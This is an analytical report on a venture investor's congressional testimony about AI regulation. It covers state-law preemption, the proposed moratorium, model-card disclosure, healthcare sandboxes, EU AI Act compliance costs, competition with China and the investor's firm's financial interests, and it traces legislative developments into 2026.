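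"Everything I am recommending here are things we do at General Catalyst," Bhargava told Lee, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. He noted that the firm has only about 200 people. This is a fair reply to the concern that such rules would overwhelm small companies, because the startups the firm backs have supposedly been through something similar already. But companies would probably spend much more preparing a federal disclosure, because competitors could see it or it could be used in a lawsuit. An investor's questions are private, and a company that answers them badly loses at most the investment.

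It is hard to judge how demanding the checks are. Bhargava named Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral as investments made under this standard, but he named no company that had failed it, and the firm does not appear to have published its criteria or results. Many AI startups build on other companies' models and may know little about how those models were trained. He did not explain how the firm handles the second check for these startups. The founder's account of possible harms also has a weakness, since a founder asking for money has a reason to play them down.

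### Model cards

In his written statement, Bhargava treated model cards as good practice for the industry. Lee asked whether such disclosures should be voluntary, required only for certain high-risk uses, or required across the industry. Bhargava answered that they should be required "as long as it is minimalistic".

This went further than both his statement and Taneja's preference for self-regulation. It also concerned how companies build their models, while Taneja had wanted regulation to move to applications. Bhargava may not have intended to depart from either, since his answer was brief and Lee had offered him a choice that his statement did not address.

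Bhargava did not choose between Lee's second and third options, so it is unclear whether he would require model cards from everyone or only for high-risk uses. He did not describe a minimal card either. Lee had also asked what lawmakers should avoid when writing rules for early-stage and open-source developers. He told her to consult startups and not write the rules "in a vacuum", but did not ask for an exemption.

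His main condition was that the regulator have staff who could discuss the rules with companies and evaluate what they sent in. He said European auditors had asked companies in the firm's portfolio for material on three models, and that more than a year later the companies had heard almost nothing. He objected to "massive audits" of this kind, although he also recommended audits. Presumably he meant smaller ones, which companies would run themselves from early on.

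Trahan had earlier quoted his call for a transparent framework and asked what meaningful transparency requirements would look like. He discussed Europe's difficulties instead, and she moved on.

### A sandbox for AI in healthcare

Representative Diana Harshbarger asked Bhargava whether he knew of successful sandboxes that Congress could consider. He named Hippocratic AI, a General Catalyst company that makes an AI nurse, and mentioned that someone from the company was in the room. He said that nurses spend 42% or more of their time on menial tasks and that hospitals with overworked nurses have 7% more deaths. He gave no source for either number.

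Bhargava was describing where a sandbox might help, since he did not say that Hippocratic had been through one. Under his proposal, the government, the companies and their investors would watch a healthcare product in use, and the government would use the results to write rules for AI in healthcare. This could be better than writing rules before anyone has seen the product at work. But investors profit if the trial goes well, and Bhargava did not say who would set the safety limits or decide when to end it.

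Bilirakis was interested and asked how far along the nursing software was. The exchange was useful publicity for Hippocratic, whether or not it helped the case for sandboxes.

The firm returned to the idea that summer, after the Trump administration had published a national plan for AI. General Catalyst's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an article for founders that does not carry Bhargava's name, welcomes the plan's emphasis on regulatory sandboxes and again cites Hippocratic. It also advises healthcare companies to compare states' regulations before choosing where to launch. Differing state laws can therefore benefit a startup that doesn't need the whole country at once, because it can begin where the rules suit it. Bhargava had not mentioned this benefit to Congress.

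### Did he support the moratorium?

Bhargava did not mention the moratorium in his written statement or at the hearing. Going through the panel, Obernolte nevertheless described him as "supportive but with some caveats", Kak as very opposed, and Thierer as strongly supportive. He then asked Heather, who said the Chamber of Commerce would support the moratorium.

Obernolte did not ask Bhargava to confirm this, and Bhargava did not correct him, even when answering later questions from several other members. Bhargava may have accepted the description or seen no reason to contradict a friendly congressman. The two may also have discussed the subject beforehand. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, picked out a quotation from each witness. The other three quotations are about the moratorium, but Bhargava's is about preferring a national framework to a patchwork.

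Most of what Bhargava said about the states was consistent with supporting the moratorium. He thought they lacked the capacity to follow the technology, and he told Joyce that a federal solution would serve patients better. But he also said that state legislators often had "the best intentions" and that a complete absence of guardrails would be dangerous. The moratorium would have suspended state guardrails before there were federal ones. His views fit most easily with a federal AI law that preempted state laws, and perhaps with a short pause while Congress wrote it. They don't establish that he supported the ten-year moratorium that the House was considering.

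The printed record of the hearing may give a clearer answer in Bhargava's written replies to members' follow-up questions. The table of contents lists the replies at page 229, but the web edition omits their text. The Institute's list of recent policy work includes nothing later under his name, and the firm's August article does not mention the moratorium.

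## Where his claims are disputed, and what the evidence shows

### Do differing state laws hurt startups most?

Bhargava's main evidence that state-by-state rules hurt startups was Tagomi, which he said lacked the lawyers and compliance staff to work through each state's rules. Its licensing record supports this only in part. The paperwork must have taken a larger share of Tagomi's budget than of Coinbase's, but Tagomi more than doubled the number of states it covered in roughly a year.

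Brokerage licences also differ from most state AI laws because a state can bar a broker from serving its residents until it grants a licence, while most AI laws let a company start at once and regulate what it must disclose, test or avoid. But Tagomi's case supports Bhargava's argument in one respect. Its federal registration did not replace any of its state licences, and a federal AI law without preemption would likewise leave startups subject to state laws.

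Nobody at the hearing could say how much state AI laws cost. Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, the first state to pass a broad AI law, asked Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce for figures. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Heather cited an estimate of €330,000 for complying with one element of the EU's AI Act, then said he didn't know of good data on Colorado's law, because states were mostly not enforcing such laws yet. The European figure appears to come from a 2021 study for the European Commission, where it was the top of the range for a company that had to build a quality management system from scratch.

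The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) later made the same fixed-cost argument as Bhargava to the White House. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the costs are.

General Catalyst's policy arm, the General Catalyst Institute, has helped produce a cost estimate, though for Europe. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) studied the technical standards that will spell out the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Jäck works for the Institute, and Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems. A summary published by the OECD, *Making digital regulation work*, puts the likely cost of following the standards at about €200,000 a year and up for small and medium-sized companies. That would be a tenth of the budget of a startup that spends €2 million a year. Large companies would pay much more in total, so the cost is not entirely fixed, but they could absorb it more easily.

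These costs come from a single law that covers the whole EU, so one demanding law can seriously burden a small company even without a patchwork. A startup could be better off under several light state laws than under one heavy federal law. Bhargava asks for federal rules that are "minimalistic", and his case depends on that as much as on the rules being federal.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute disputed his description of the state laws. She told the subcommittee that about half of the states' proposed AI legislation dealt with deepfakes, and that other measures targeted scams or required companies to disclose their use of AI in areas such as healthcare and employment. If she is right, the figure of 1,000 bills greatly overstates the burden, since a deepfake law would hardly affect a company that automates bookkeeping.

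Kak also pointed out that many of AI's customers are small businesses. Without state protections, these businesses would be more exposed to sellers who make unsupported claims. She added that small developers who build on a large company's model need information from that company to find out why something went wrong. Bhargava spoke mainly for startups that sell AI and did not address the interests of those that buy it.

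Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made a better argument than the one based on the number of bills. He said states define "developer", "deployer", "consequential decision" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. A startup may therefore have to pay a lawyer in each state just to learn that a law does not apply to it. Kak did not answer this point.

Some states have reduced the burden by exempting small companies. Colorado's 2024 law excuses many companies with fewer than 50 employees from some of its duties when they use AI that others developed. California's 2025 safety law for the most advanced models puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But another California law, AB 2013, makes developers of any size post a summary of their training data if they offer generative AI to the public. Bhargava proposed something very similar at the federal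 level.

He is probably right that a state law costs a startup more, relative to its size, than it costs Google, provided the law applies to both. But many state laws don't apply to startups, and there is still no good estimate of what the rest cost them.

### Should Congress stop the states first?

Thierer wanted the ten-year moratorium to give AI companies "breathing space" while Congress worked out national rules. He argued that it would not leave people unprotected, and in his written testimony he listed laws that already apply to AI, including those on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products. Heather agreed that a "timeout" was sensible and said that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves.

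Kak replied that general laws mostly work after the damage is done, through slow and expensive lawsuits. She gave the example of a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI. No court can remedy that, and she argued that if general laws were enough to deter such products, companies would not keep releasing them. Her strongest examples involved children and people whom a faulty system had denied benefits. They are less relevant to whether a state should regulate an AI tool for accountants, for example.

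The members disagreed about how a moratorium would affect Congress. Obernolte thought it would force everyone to negotiate, and said he would prefer it to last months rather than years. He blamed the states for the failure of a national privacy law, because they had passed their own laws first and then defended them. Trahan thought a moratorium would make Congress less likely to act, since the companies that had lobbied against the privacy bill would already have what they wanted. Representative Kim Schrier, also a Democrat, wanted national protections to come before preemption.

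The precedent Thierer cites partly supports Trahan. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 began as a three-year ban on certain state and local internet taxes, but Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. It was also much narrower than the AI moratorium, since it restricted taxes and left states free to regulate what companies did online.

Bhargava's position was between the two sides. Like Thierer and Heather, he opposed state regulation of AI, but he also wanted binding federal rules, and he urged Congress to create a framework faster than it had in the past. When Joyce invited him to say that the patchwork put patients' lives at risk, he criticized the patchwork but did not say that state laws were causing deaths.

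The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounted that President Trump called for a single federal standard in November and issued an executive order on a national AI policy in December. In the order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president cannot repeal state laws, and Jung concluded that preemption would still need a bipartisan deal in Congress.

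The pressure worked in at least one state. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a law for the most advanced AI models. The bill failed in the state senate after a letter from the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator. Illinois, however, passed a safety bill for such models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

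Some AI companies had by then accepted state safety laws. Anthropic endorsed California's in September 2025, though it said it would prefer federal rules, and both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of New York's that December. These companies are large enough to comply, so their support is little evidence of how a ten-person startup would fare, but it does weaken the idea that leading AI companies naturally oppose state regulation.

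In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan, who had argued opposite sides at the hearing, released a draft bill together. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described its terms, which are considerably narrower than the moratorium's.

| | 2025 moratorium | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Three years |
| State laws on developing AI models | Blocked | Blocked |
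| State laws on using AI | Blocked if they single out AI | Remain in force |
| New federal safety duties | None | For developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |

The draft is closer than the moratorium to what Bhargava requested, because it would pair preemption with federal rules. But it would help many of the companies he invests in much less. Hippocratic AI and the AI roll-ups sell services that use AI, and states could still regulate those uses separately. The draft would also block California's AB 2013, and its safety duties fall on the largest developers, so a small developer might have to disclose less about its data than Bhargava told Lee it should.

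Safety groups objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". It described the 2025 moratorium as replacing state laws with "essentially nothing".

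*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a later House bill on oversight of the most advanced models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models goes well beyond anything Bhargava proposed and resembles the prior approval that Guthrie had warned against at the hearing.

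A year and a half after the hearing, Bhargava's national framework does not exist, and the states have kept legislating. At the end of November 2026, Congress was still debating, and the technology industry had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), writing with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control but thinks a federal standard is possible.

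### Did regulation hold Europe back?

Guthrie, who chairs the full committee, asked Bhargava for an example of a European rule that goes too far. Bhargava said he thought it was Article 10 of the AI Act that required a dataset to be "relevant, representative, free of errors, and complete". He said he had worked in technology for over a decade and had probably never seen a dataset without errors.

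His wording closely matches the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, which lawmakers later softened. The version they enacted in 2024 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and most software for bookkeeping or call centres would fall outside it. Bhargava was speaking from memory, but the final text had been public for ten months, and lawmakers had largely met his objection.

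His firm's own policy arm had a better complaint, which was that developers can't easily tell what "best extent possible" means until technical standards explain it. According to *Making digital regulation work*, the European standards bodies were planning about 35 standards, and a company might need 6–12 months to adopt just one. Most would not be finished until the end of 2025 or early 2026, while most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The study's interviews therefore support a longer transition and fewer standards, which is a more modest conclusion than saying Europe should not have regulated.

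Bhargava's other example was the audits that he said had gone unanswered for more than a year. He did not name the companies, the auditors or the law involved. The law was almost certainly not the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, only nine months before the hearing. The audits may have concerned data protection, which the EU has regulated much longer. If his account is accurate, it shows an agency that asked for more than it could evaluate, and an American regulator could easily make the same mistake.

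Trahan questioned the larger claim that regulation explains Europe's lack of technology giants. She credited American success to public research funding, immigration, lenient bankruptcy laws and a tolerance for risk, and said research suggested these mattered more than Europe's technology laws. Her argument closely resembles that of Anu Bradford, a law professor whose article on the "false choice" between regulation and innovation went into the hearing's record.

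Bhargava agreed with much of this. He said that immigrants or their children had founded 46% of the Fortune 500, that General Catalyst had started in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to be near Harvard and MIT, and that Europe's 24 official languages made it harder to build a large company there. He conceded that "a plethora of factors" had held Europe back, but still thought regulation was one of them.

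The concession is well founded, because Europe had fallen far behind in technology long before it had an AI law. The AI Act therefore can't be the original cause, though earlier privacy and competition laws may have contributed. Heather's own figures also fit the broader explanation. He said private AI investment in the United States in 2024 was 24 times that in the United Kingdom, which had left the EU and is not bound by the AI Act at home.

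Representative Russell Fry and Thierer both cited a newspaper report that European businesses spend 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations. The figure seems to come from a survey that Amazon's cloud business commissioned, in which companies estimated their own spending. But in interviews reported in *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), companies and other stakeholders broadly welcomed the AI Act and valued having the same rules across the member states, although some with high-risk systems had trouble finding out how to comply. This supports Bhargava's preference for one framework over many but weakens his suggestion that Europe's framework has mainly done harm.

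### How close is China?

When Fulcher asked whether the United States still led in AI, Bhargava said yes, but not by much. He estimated that many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent of the way" to the best American ones. He also counted four or five leading American labs and about two in China. The Chinese count soon looked too low, as Moonshot and Zhipu both released strong models that summer, in addition to DeepSeek and Alibaba.

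Bhargava's figure was reasonable as an impression, but he did not say what the percentage measured, so nobody could have checked it. The percentage depends heavily on the test. If an American model scores 90% on an easy exam and a Chinese model scores 80%, the Chinese model is 89% of the way there. On a harder exam, the same two models might score 40% and 20%, which would lower the figure to 50%. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at only 1.7% in February 2025, using a public ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers.

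A delay in months is easier to interpret than a percentage. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. This agrees with his general view that the American lead was real but small. But if models change every three to six months, as he said, a seven-month delay is one or two generations, which is a bigger disadvantage than a reader would infer from "85 to 90 percent."

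The implications of the close race for regulation are less clear. Trahan complained that the industry used competition with China to justify "a full deregulatory agenda". But China regulates AI too. Representative Harshbarger noted that its 2023 rules for generative AI exempt organizations that research or develop the technology without offering it to the public. Chinese labs have stayed within months of American labs under rules that include political censorship of their chatbots' public output. Regulation evidently doesn't have to stop a country from keeping up, at least if it exempts research.

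Regulation played a fairly small part in Bhargava's own explanation of the American lead. He told Harshbarger that the country had to match China's infrastructure spending, and that its real advantage was its universities and startups. He asked for more university funding. Kak, who agreed with him on little else, warned the subcommittee about $4 billion in cuts to the National Institutes of Health. On this view, cutting research funding could damage the American lead as much as having different laws in all fifty states.

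### What General Catalyst stands to gain

General Catalyst owns stakes in Anthropic, Mistral and hundreds of smaller companies. The firm says its Institute helps portfolio companies with "advocacy engagement" and "regulatory and risk navigation", so speaking to governments on their behalf is part of what the firm provides. Bhargava was open about this, and referred at the hearing to the startups "that we represent".

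The Institute's European research has a similar connection. The 23 companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed included Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Carlson told the Senate in 2023 that General Catalyst led a €209 million funding round for Helsing. Companies that must follow the standards are an obvious group to ask about costs, but they benefit if lawmakers think the costs are high.

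The firm's stakes complicate Bhargava's contrast between startups and Big Tech. He named OpenAI and Anthropic as proof of what startups can do, but both had billions of dollars in backing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Kak argued that the newer AI companies depend on Big Tech for computing power and access to customers. Anthropic can also afford lawyers in every state. Bhargava's argument fits the small companies, and rules that help them do not necessarily help Anthropic. Under the 2026 draft, for example, Anthropic would have federal safety duties that a new competitor would not.

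The firm's companies also don't all want the same thing. Two weeks after the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium as too blunt. If Bhargava did favour it, as Obernolte said, he disagreed with the head of one of the firm's most valuable investments. The mandatory disclosures he suggested to Lee would also create work for the companies he funds, though perhaps less than for competitors that haven't been through the firm's checks.

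None of this makes his argument wrong, and Heather's missing data on compliance costs could confirm or refute it without reference to General Catalyst. His interest matters more for claims that depend on his word, such as the unanswered audits and the firm's four checks on AI companies. General Catalyst could make those claims easier to believe by naming the auditors and publishing the criteria.
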